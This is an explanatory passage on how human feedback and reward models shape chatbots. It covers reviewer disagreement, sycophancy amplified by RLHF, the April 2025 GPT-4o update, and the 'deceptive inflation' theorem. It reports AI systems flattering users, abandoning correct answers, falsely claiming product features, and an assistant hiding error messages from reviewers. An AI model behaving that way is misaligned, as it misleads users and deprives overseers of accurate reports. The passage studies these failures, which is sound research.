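In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reversed labels affect a reward model by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a growing share of pairs from HH-RLHF, a public collection of people's choices between chatbot answers. Swapping 16% of the pairs halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers for a small reward model, while a larger model required 33%. A few reviewers deliberately reversing their labels would affect a much smaller share of the pairs.

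Developers usually test a reward model by counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels, this accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so developers could easily miss the damage. Reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the clearest differences left it largely intact. Tired reviewers presumably make most of their mistakes on close pairs, but they would still get about half of those pairs right by luck, so Wu's test is harsher than ordinary tiredness.

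### How to measure agreement

Developers often have no correct answers to check reviewers against, so they give the same item to several people and see how often their verdicts match. The raw percentage is misleading, because two people who choose at random between two options will match half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

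Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two reviewers agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. In the InstructGPT study, reviewers agreed about 73% of the time. On a balanced two-way choice, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.46, a little under half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

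The correction matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two reviewers each label 90% of answers safe. By chance, they would both say "safe" on 81% of answers and both say "unsafe" on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. That is far worse than the InstructGPT reviewers' result, although the raw agreement is higher.

Newer figures are scarce. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that most major RLHF papers give no agreement statistics in their methods sections. Wu had 50 people judge pairs from HH-RLHF, and their choices matched the existing labels 56% of the time. The original figure for HH-RLHF was 63% agreement between its reviewers and the researchers. If the choices were balanced, these correspond to kappas of about 0.12 and 0.26.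 Wu's participants were online volunteers on a paid research platform, not trained contractors, so the lower figure may be a poor guide to agreement on a project with careful instructions.

Agreement also gives a rough idea of accuracy, but only under strong assumptions. If each pair has one right answer and two reviewers are each right with probability $p$, independently of each other, they agree with probability

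$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

For 73% agreement, $p$ is about 84%. If the reviewers make the same mistakes, they can agree this often but be right much less often.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Jafari and colleagues tested whether experts in a subject agree more, using answers to people in mental distress. They wrote prompts about problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders, and had GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answer 90. Three certified psychiatrists used a detailed five-point rubric to rate all 360 answers on eight criteria, including empathy and the severity of possible harm. They did not know which model had written each answer. Before rating, they spent 90 minutes together practising on other examples and discussing their differences.

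The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which suits numerical ratings. Roughly, it estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. Researchers conventionally call anything below 0.40 poor. The ICC was 0.27 over all the criteria and ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on individual criteria.

The reviewers agreed least where mistakes could be deadly or close to it. For answers that might support suicidal thoughts, a rating was on average 0.60 points away from the mean of the three reviewers' ratings, and the distance was about the same for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. It was smallest, at 0.46, for answers about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

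Psychiatrists also disagree about patients, even when they can meet them. In trials of DSM-5, the standard American manual of diagnoses, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the condition.

On one criterion, whether an answer made the limits of an AI clear, there is very good evidence that the three psychiatrists differed on principle and not through error. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 answers that psychiatrist A gave a 4. Random error would not produce such a pattern. Interviews afterwards showed that A and C were applying different standards, either of which a reasonable clinician could defend. C gave high marks only to answers that explicitly reminded the user that they came from an AI and not a professional, while for A it was enough that an answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

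Jafari and colleagues extend this explanation to the disagreement as a whole. According to the interviews, psychiatrist A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. B worried that a safe answer could be so cold that the person would close the chat, and C worried that advice suited to one culture could be wrong for another. These priorities reflect recognisable schools of thought, and A did rate more generously than C in 52% of comparisons and less generously in 15%.

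The wider claim is harder to establish. Each psychiatrist rated each answer only once, so we don't know how consistent their own ratings would have been. The paper also describes 5 as the best score on every criterion but later takes C's high harm scores to mean that C saw more harm, so it is unclear what those scores meant. The ICC the team used also counts a difference in strictness as disagreement. Two teachers can give an essay 8 and 6 and still agree that it is better than the next one, so some of the disagreement might disappear if the psychiatrists only had to choose the better of two answers.

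The psychiatrists in this study disagreed despite their expertise. There were only three, all trained in the United States, so the study can't show how experts in general behave, and the paper presents it as an existence proof.

### When people defend a choice they did not make

Wu's main experiment suggests that interviews and written reasons are weak evidence of whether a judgement was careful. The 50 participants each made 20 comparisons, in which they read a conversation, chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice on a new page. In four of the 20, that page showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it.

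People missed the swap in 91% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 participants never reported one. One participant chose an answer saying that Lucifer's name comes from the planet Venus. The page then showed them the other answer, which said that Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and "the sun". The participant praised this second answer as specific and accurate.

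The method comes from earlier experiments in which people chose between photographs of faces and missed 87% of the swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. Some of Wu's participants may have noticed more than they reported. Nine reported no swaps at the time but described them in a questionnaire at the end, and some of the explanations participants gave fitted the answer they had really chosen.

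Swaps were easy to miss in the experiment because the page showed only one answer, and both answers were unfamiliar texts on subjects people had no stake in. The experiment also doesn't show that the original choices were bad. In ordinary work, nobody swaps the answers, and the software records the click before the reviewer explains it. Wu argues more broadly that people partly construct their preferences while answering, so page layout or question wording can change them. His swaps are consistent with this, but they test only whether people remember and stand by a choice they have just made.

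This result is a problem for anyone who asks reviewers to justify their ratings. Explanations for swapped answers were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write, so a supervisor could not have used length or writing time to pick them out. The result also weakens the evidence from the psychiatrists' interviews, since people can sincerely give reasons that did not guide them. The exception is C's rule about reminders, because C's ratings had followed it in hundreds of cases before anyone asked C to explain them.

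### What a majority can repair

The usual remedy for unreliable reviewers is to use more of them. Suppose three reviewers each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

If reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority vote of three is right 78% of the time, and the majority vote of five is right 84% of the time. This is why many mediocre judgements can train a good reward model, and the same arithmetic applies when several judges vote after a debate.

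The improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. Suppose one pair in five contains a trap that catches every reviewer, like the ibuprofen, and reviewers are right 87.5% of the time on the other pairs. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of three is now right only 77% of the time. Even a thousand reviewers could not do better than 80%, because they would all get the trap pairs wrong.

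Reviewers who share a blind spot also look more reliable than independent ones. Two of them would agree on about 83% of pairs, compared with 58% for two independent reviewers with the same accuracy. A developer who selected reviewers for high agreement would therefore prefer the group with the shared blind spot. Voting would not remove a shared liking for flattering answers either.

On a hard question, a majority vote can be less accurate than a single reviewer. If only 40% of reviewers can see that a proof is wrong, the majority of a panel of three will see it about 35% of the time, and a larger panel will do worse still. One pharmacist is more useful for catching a drug interaction than any number of people who have not heard of it.

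A second review is also less independent than it looks. The mathematicians who approve a question on R's platform see the answer he proposed, and agreeing with it is quickest. To get independent judgements, a firm would have to hide the first verdict until the second reviewer had given theirs, and so pay for the same work twice.

### Whose judgement should count

Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raised the ICC from 0.27 to about 0.53. By the standard formula, averaging about nine similar psychiatrists would raise it above 0.75, which researchers conventionally call excellent. Another panel of nine would then give similar averages, but those averages would still mix different views. If A gives an answer 4 for its boundaries and C gives it 2, the average is 3, which neither of them thinks is the right score.

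A vote can also produce an incoherent result even when each voter is perfectly coherent. Imagine three answers to someone in crisis: one gives a helpline number immediately, one listens first and one starts by explaining that it comes from an AI. Three reviewers might rank them like this:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Helpline | Listening | Explanation |
| Second reviewer | Listening | Explanation | Helpline |
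| Third reviewer | Explanation | Helpline | Listening |

Two of the three reviewers prefer the helpline to listening, two prefer listening to the explanation, and two prefer the explanation to the helpline, so no answer wins overall. A reward model fitted to these choices alone with the Bradley-Terry formula would give all three answers the same score, as if the reviewers had no preference.

There is still a case for aggregating, because the chatbot has to give a person in crisis an answer and can't show them a distribution of psychiatric opinion. Averaging keeps any one expert from controlling the result, and it cancels the misclicks and lapses that are mixed in with differences of principle. It also takes little work and is easy to describe, so outsiders can at least see what the developer did.

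Jafari and colleagues object that averaging experts' ratings looks neutral but is a policy choice. Strict rules about boundaries may stop some people relying too much on a chatbot but drive away others who have nobody else to talk to. Someone should choose between those harms openly, whereas averaging produces an outcome that nobody chose. The team wants experts to state their approach before rating, and developers to keep the ratings separate and disclose which approaches shaped the system. Where experts disagree sharply, the system should behave more cautiously or pass the case to a person.

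Keeping disagreement visible is the better default for questions of value that no reference book can settle, such as how often a chatbot should remind a distressed person that it is a machine. This is mainly because developers can average the ratings later but can't recover the separate views from an average. For questions of fact, it would be a mistake to preserve both sides. A drug reference can settle whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, and developers should reject the answer of a reviewer who thinks it is. In practice, fact and value are often mixed. To separate them, a developer has to ask reviewers for their reasons, which have the weaknesses that Wu found.

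Disagreement among reviewers reflects only the views of the people included. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers and community health workers might judge the answers differently from any psychiatrist. Reviewers also don't set the standards alone. The contractors on Project Lily mark down emojis and flattery because OpenAI's guidelines require it, regardless of their own preferences. High agreement on such a project may mean only that everyone has read the same instructions.

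The choice is easier for a system with a narrow purpose. A crisis line can give more weight to psychiatrists who share its approach. A general chatbot doesn't know whether the next user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger, and A's standard might suit one and C's the other. It would have to work out from the conversation which standard to apply, and Jafari and colleagues regard that as an open problem.

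## When approval and benefit come apart

Reviewers can understand two answers and still reward the worse one. Suppose a man shows a chatbot an angry email to his boss and asks whether to send it. One reply praises his courage, and the other warns that the email could get him fired and suggests waiting until morning. Judging the replies takes no special knowledge, but he gives the first a thumbs up because it feels better.

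The first reply is an example of sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear instead of what is accurate. Reviewers may also favour an answer because it is long, confident or well written, or because it pleases them, even if they later regret following it.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The chatbots praised a poem or an argument more when users said they liked it or had written it. When users questioned a correct answer, the chatbots often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong one. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell even when users suggested a wrong answer hesitantly, by up to 27% for Llama 2.

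To find out whether reviewers had encouraged this, the team took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, the collection Wu later used. GPT-4 described each pair by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of those choices. Still, no single feature changed the probability that an answer was chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favoured truthful answers.

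Agreement is often the right response, since users are often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim calls for correction or doubt. They had an AI judge assess the user's claims and place each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. On a test set of 299 answers, the judge matched the majority verdict of three of the researchers 92% of the time. They then applied it to three collections of human choices:

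| | Preferred answer agreed more | Equally | Less | Gap on false claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

The gap in the last column is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. Across all claims, the gap is 10.6 points for HH-RLHF, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and 1.5 for Community Alignment. For true factual claims, where agreeing is appropriate, it is about 14 points in the first two collections. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because reviewers generally like agreement.

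The differences between the collections may come from who was judging. On Chatbot Arena, an open website, real users compare answers. HH-RLHF used paid workers who judged as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment recruited people in five countries to capture a range of values. Someone who has just described a quarrel with a sister probably cares more about being in the right than a paid stranger does. But the collections also contain different questions and answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who judged.

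Overall, people only weakly prefer agreement. Excluding ties, they chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Even a preference this small can do harm, because training can turn it into a habit of agreeing.

### How a mild preference becomes a habit

Suppose reviewers prefer a flattering reply to a frank one 62% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5.

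Let β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, be 0.1. The best policy then multiplies the odds of the flattering reply by exp(0.5 / 0.1), or about 148. Suppose the starting model flatters in 10% of its answers and is frank in the other 90%. After training, the share of flattery is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 148}{0.10 \times 148 + 0.90 \times 1} \approx 0.94$$

Reviewers who chose flattery 62% of the time have produced a policy that flatters 94% of the time. Only a strong penalty prevents this. With a β of 1, flattery would rise to about 15%. If reviewers instead preferred the frank reply 62% of the time, a β of 0.1 would reduce flattery to less than 0.1%.

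Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the general condition. They consider questions that reveal a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with it and those that correct it. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let $m_1$ be the average of exp(reward / β) over the agreeing answers, and $m_0$ the same average over the correcting ones. Training then changes the share of agreeing answers by

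$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

Sycophancy increases whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$. In the example, $m_1$ is 148, $m_0$ is 1 and $p$ is 0.1, so sycophancy increases by 84 percentage points. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here.)

When training is gentle, this condition just means that agreeing answers score higher on average, but when training is strong, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 0, while 19 in 20 flattering answers score −0.2 and the remaining one scores 1. Flattery scores lower on average, and with a β of 1 it becomes slightly rarer. With a β of 0.1, which makes training stronger, the policy produces the one high-scoring kind of flattery more than 99% of the time.

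Shapira and colleagues note that amplification nearly disappears if the starting model is so confident in the facts that it almost never agrees with a false belief. Under strong optimisation, though, such agreement has to be very rare at the start. With the original reward gap and a β of 0.1, flattery rises from 1% of answers to 60%, or from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.5%.

The paper calculates the reward gap from pairs of answers, one agreeing and one correcting. For each pair, it takes the logarithm of the odds that reviewers prefer the agreeing answer, then averages over the pairs. If the average is positive, the reward model will score agreement higher. A few lopsided pairs can change the sign of the average. If reviewers prefer agreement 62% of the time on nine pairs but only 1% of the time on a tenth, the average is slightly negative.

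These results assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model flexible enough to fit them, and training that reaches the best possible policy. If reviewers' choices don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the link between their bias and the reward holds only when the bias is large compared with the errors in the fit. Real training stops early and generalises from one question to another, so the 94% shows the direction and possible size of the effect but is not a forecast.

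The paper also tested publicly available reward models. For each question containing a user's mistake, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where agreement had scored higher and less sycophantic on the rest, as the theory predicts.

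The proposed correction subtracts a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops amplification is β log($m_1$/$m_0$), or zero if that is negative. In the example, it is 0.1 × log(148), or 0.5, which cancels the reward gap and leaves flattery at 10%. Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that don't increase sycophancy, the one trained with this penalty is closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

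The researchers have not tested the correction in a full training run, and it depends on software that can recognise both a false belief and agreement with it. That is easy for a quiz question with a known answer. For the man with the angry email, someone would first have to decide that his view of his boss was wrong. The correction also only prevents sycophancy from increasing, so any already in the starting model remains.

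A rubric, like a reviewer, can reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After training on 20 such rubrics, a small model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics that favoured the opposite values. The difference is modest, and the team had picked values likely to cause this problem. Rubrics for 20 randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

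### Length, confidence and polish

A preference for long answers is often reasonable, because a longer answer can cover more. This becomes a problem when the reward model learns to reward length itself. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model, for example, undervalued edits that improved a summary by shortening it. Wu found that this tendency grows as the labels get worse. The correlation between an answer's length and its learned reward was 0.16 with the original labels, and 0.39 when he reversed half of them at random, which left no information about what people preferred.

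Writing style can also earn an answer more approval than its content deserves. Sharma and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes rated a convincingly written answer that confirmed a user's mistake above a correct answer.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied confidence and polish together in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit" as speech produced without regard for its truth. The study's main test is a simulated shop with 1,200 scenarios. A customer needs a product with a certain feature and can see the prices of three options. The chatbot can also see a table of their features, with some entries missing.

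The team compared small Llama models before and after training for customer satisfaction at the end of the conversation. In one scenario, a customer needs a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the vacuums have one, and the cheaper costs $302. The third costs $268, but the table doesn't give its filter type. Before training, the chatbot recommended the $302 vacuum. After training, it recommended the $268 one as "the cheapest option that may meet your requirement".

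For a more controlled test, the team took the cheapest product in each scenario and set the feature to present, absent or unlisted. A language model then read the chatbot's reply and classified what it had claimed. These are the results for Llama-3-8b:

| What the chatbot's table showed | Claimed the feature was present, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
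| Unlisted | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When the table did not list the feature, 62.3% of the chatbot's replies expressed uncertainty before training, compared with 9.7% afterwards.

The team tested whether training had confused the chatbot about the products or had weakened the link between its claims and its information. They asked the model directly, in a multiple-choice question, whether a product had the feature, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as a measure of its belief. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the chatbot's claims to customers. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs perfectly (or reverse them perfectly, as a consistent liar's would), and 1 means they are uncorrelated. Training raised the index by 0.285.

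Satisfaction rose at the same time. After training, more than 80% of replies got the top rating of 5, which the paper calls a 48% increase. This could mean a rise from about 54% or from about 32%, depending on whether the increase is relative or in percentage points. An AI judge also counted four kinds of misleading language. In the shop, the paper reports increases of:

- 57.8% for paltering (true statements that mislead by leaving something out)
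- 55.6% for unverified claims
- 39.8% for empty rhetoric
- 26.8% for weasel words (vague phrases that avoid a firm statement)

On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 kinds of assistant, the increases were only about 8–10%.

There are several good reasons to doubt these measurements. A larger Llama model, rather than people, played the customers and also supplied the feedback for training. The AI judge's instructions list "might" and "could" as weasel words, so it could count an honest statement of uncertainty against a chatbot. The ten people who assessed each example barely agreed about what was misleading. Their agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AI judge matched their majority 70–90% of the time, but the team checked this on the broader scenarios and not in the shop, where the increases were largest.

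The results on false claims are harder to dismiss because they come from comparing what the chatbot told the customer with a table whose contents the researchers chose, which requires no judgement about what counts as rhetoric. They show convincingly that training small models only on immediate satisfaction can make them much less truthful. We can't infer from them how large the effect is in commercial chatbots, whose developers also reward accuracy. The simulated customer also couldn't see the table, so part of the problem was that it had no way to detect the error.

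### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT had a similar problem a few months before *Machine Bullshit* appeared. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post on the subject.

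OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

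Before release, OpenAI ran automated tests on the new model and gave it to a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, though none of the tests measured sycophancy, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

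OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the unease of a few people who could not quantify their concern. It released the model because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it could see that the model was misbehaving. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

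The user trial was poorly suited to finding this fault. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people use the model. If training on thumbs ratings had taught the model to please people even when that made it less useful, a trial that counted thumbs ratings would have shown an improvement. The testers' impressions were vague, but they were the only check that did not depend on users' immediate approval.

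Thumbs ratings may also be especially prone to rewarding agreement, because the person rating the answer is often the person whose belief it addresses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models trained on ratings from people who wrote the question themselves will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent reviewers. They have not tested this, though the high figure for Chatbot Arena is consistent with it.

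OpenAI's account is the best available but leaves the cause uncertain. OpenAI gives no figures and does not report what happened when it removed the thumbs signal alone. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI saw it worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested 14 models on questions designed to provoke sycophancy, and found that a one-paragraph profile of the user raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The profile had this effect without further training, so approval during training can't be the only cause of sycophancy.

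OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers' impressions.

### Judging an answer by its consequences

OpenAI admitted in its first post that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*). The obvious alternative is to ask people later. The man with the angry email could rate the chatbot's advice after a month, when he knows whether he still has a job.

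Delayed feedback is slow to collect, and many people will not reply. Those who do may credit or blame the advice for results that were due to luck. Some people will never learn how the advice affected them. A developer also can't ethically let the man on warfarin take ibuprofen to collect a more accurate rating.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, proposes having a language model predict what a user would do after a conversation and what would follow. The reviewer rates the conversation only after seeing this simulated outcome. Most of the team behind *Machine Bullshit* worked on this paper, and the models that the later study tested in the shop came from it.

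The method works because it separates the rating from expectations that the chatbot can influence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a television has the resolution a buyer needs. A purchase is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, so its expected value is 0.2 − 0.8, or −0.6. A persuasive chatbot convinces the buyer that the chance is 90%, so she expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8, and gives a high rating. If she instead rates the conversation after seeing a simulated outcome, the sales talk no longer raises her rating. The simulation may also be wrong, for example by putting the chance at 30%, but the chatbot can't change that error by talking.

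In the shop, training on immediate ratings made satisfaction rise while the real value of customers' purchases fell below zero. Training on hindsight ratings improved both. A language model supplied all these ratings, so the team also ran an experiment with 200 people. Each person chatted with one of the two trained chatbots, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

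| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value of a decision was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the required feature. For a suitable product, the value was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

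The two chatbots received similar first ratings, although one was much more useful. This is strong evidence that immediate approval can fail to reflect a large difference in benefit, at least when a single fact determines whether the customer did well. It is weaker evidence that the method would work for advice about a career or a marriage, where a simulation would have to predict years of events. Also, people who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they could not regret missing a good product.

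The experiment is also an example of a study of effects on users, in which a developer randomly assigns people to different versions of a system and measures what happens to them instead of asking which version they like. Such studies can look for harms that users would not report. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to be considerate towards others and more dependent on the AI.

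### How well approval tracks benefit

People often approve of what benefits them, and developers would lose a lot by ignoring that approval. OpenAI still considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, every question contained a mistake, and for most questions, correcting the user scored higher than agreeing. For those questions, optimising harder for the score made the answers more truthful.

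Sharma and colleagues had found similarly mixed results when they used the reward model behind Claude 2 to choose answers. Stronger selection increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others. They also got more truthful answers with the same reward model by giving it a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for the truth. The reward model had evidently learned something about truthfulness from its training data, but its scores didn't give truthfulness enough weight by default.

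Approval also seems to be less informative when developers have trained a system to earn it. In the experiment with 200 people, first ratings of the hindsight-trained chatbot correlated with the real value of people's decisions, but the team found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a weak correlation.

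## When reviewers cannot see or find the error

The man with the angry email could have worked out which reply was better for him. Many reviewers can't do this because they can't see the fault, or don't have the time or skills to find it.

In 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects, using reviewers' judgements of short clips. The policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object, where it only appeared to be grasping the object. Reviewers approved clips that looked like a grasp, and training reinforced whatever behaviour had produced them, so this didn't require any plan to fool people.

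OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped reviewers judge depth. This worked because someone had already noticed the trick and knew what information was missing. The lines would not show, for example, that a grip was too weak to lift the object. Each new fault needs its own cue, which a developer can add only after finding the fault that reviewers missed.

### Rewarding what the reviewer believes

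Theories of RLHF usually assume that reviewers see everything that happened. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the effects of training when reviewers see only part of it, as they often do. ChatGPT users rate answers without seeing the web pages the system has read, and coding assistants do much of their work in the background. The simulated customers in the shop that Liang and colleagues built had the same problem.

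In Lang and colleagues' model, the reviewer sees an incomplete record of events, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. The reviewer then judges the record by the average value of the events that could have produced it:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

Here $s$ is what happened and $o(s)$ is what the reviewer sees of it. $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability the reviewer gives to each possible course of events $s'$, and $G(s')$ is the true value of those events. If the reviewer makes enough comparisons, the reward model learns $G_{\text{obs}}$ instead of $G$. Training then favours whatever leads the reviewer to believe things went well.

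In one of the paper's examples, an assistant installs software and the reviewer reads only the log. Suppose the installation works half the time (the numbers here are invented). The assistant can install the software normally, which prints an error message if the installation fails. It can also install it with a command that hides error messages, or do nothing. A working installation is worth 10, doing nothing is worth 0, and a failure with an error message is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −8, because the user doesn't know that anything is wrong.

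An empty log could mean that the assistant did nothing or that it hid a failure. If the reviewer thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, an empty log seems to be worth 0.25 × (−8), or −2.

| Assistant's behaviour | True average value | Average value in the reviewer's eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−5) = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−8) = 1 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 |
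| Do nothing | 0 | −2 |

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, even though the reviewer suspected it might. Training would favour installing normally only if the reviewer thought more than 62.5% of empty logs came from hidden failures. Lang and colleagues calculated this kind of threshold for their own version of the example, and in simulations the assistant's behaviour switched exactly where they predicted.

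They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The overestimation error is how much the reviewer overrates what happened, or zero if the reviewer doesn't overrate it. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the reviewer. In the example, the reviewer overrates a hidden failure by 6 points. Hidden failures happen half the time, so the average error is 3, compared with 0 for installing normally. The definition does not require the system to intend the reviewer's false belief.

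### Informing the reviewer at too high a cost

The paper's other failure, *overjustification*, happens when a policy gets a reviewer to underestimate it less but does worse work as a result. Formally, its average underestimation error and its true value are both lower than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could summarise last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the time on next steps, but instead describes the work in detail for the whole hour. The adviser ends up better informed, but there is no time left to plan.

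Suppose the assistant now installs a package. The installation works 90% of the time, and prints nothing when it does. The assistant can also print a long log, which the user would rather not read. A quiet success is worth 10, a success with a long log is worth 8, a failure is worth −5 and doing nothing is worth 0.

A reviewer who thinks an empty log is equally likely to mean success or no attempt gives that log a value of 5. The quiet installation is worth 8.5 on average but appears to the reviewer to be worth 4. The installation with the long log is worth 6.7, and the reviewer values it correctly. Training therefore picks the one with the long log, and the user loses 1.8 points on average.

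A more trusting reviewer would not solve the problem. If the reviewer thinks 80% of empty logs mean success, they will score an empty log as 8, and the assistant can get that score every time by doing nothing.

### What Lang and colleagues proved

The main theorem compares the policy that looks best to the reviewer with the policy that is truly best. If the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, then the one that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the reviewer, and it applies to the policy that training would reach with unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation.

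The gap between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation minus its average underestimation. The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the truly best policy, so its gap is larger. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. In the first installation example, the gap grows from 0 to 3.

The theorem therefore does little more than classify failures. It shows that this kind of training can go wrong in only two ways, but not how often either happens or how much harm it does.

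The theorem also assumes that the reviewer has fixed values, averages over everything that might have happened, and chooses between options according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Lang and colleagues admit that real people don't do this. They consider the assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad, which is plausible, but they don't prove it.

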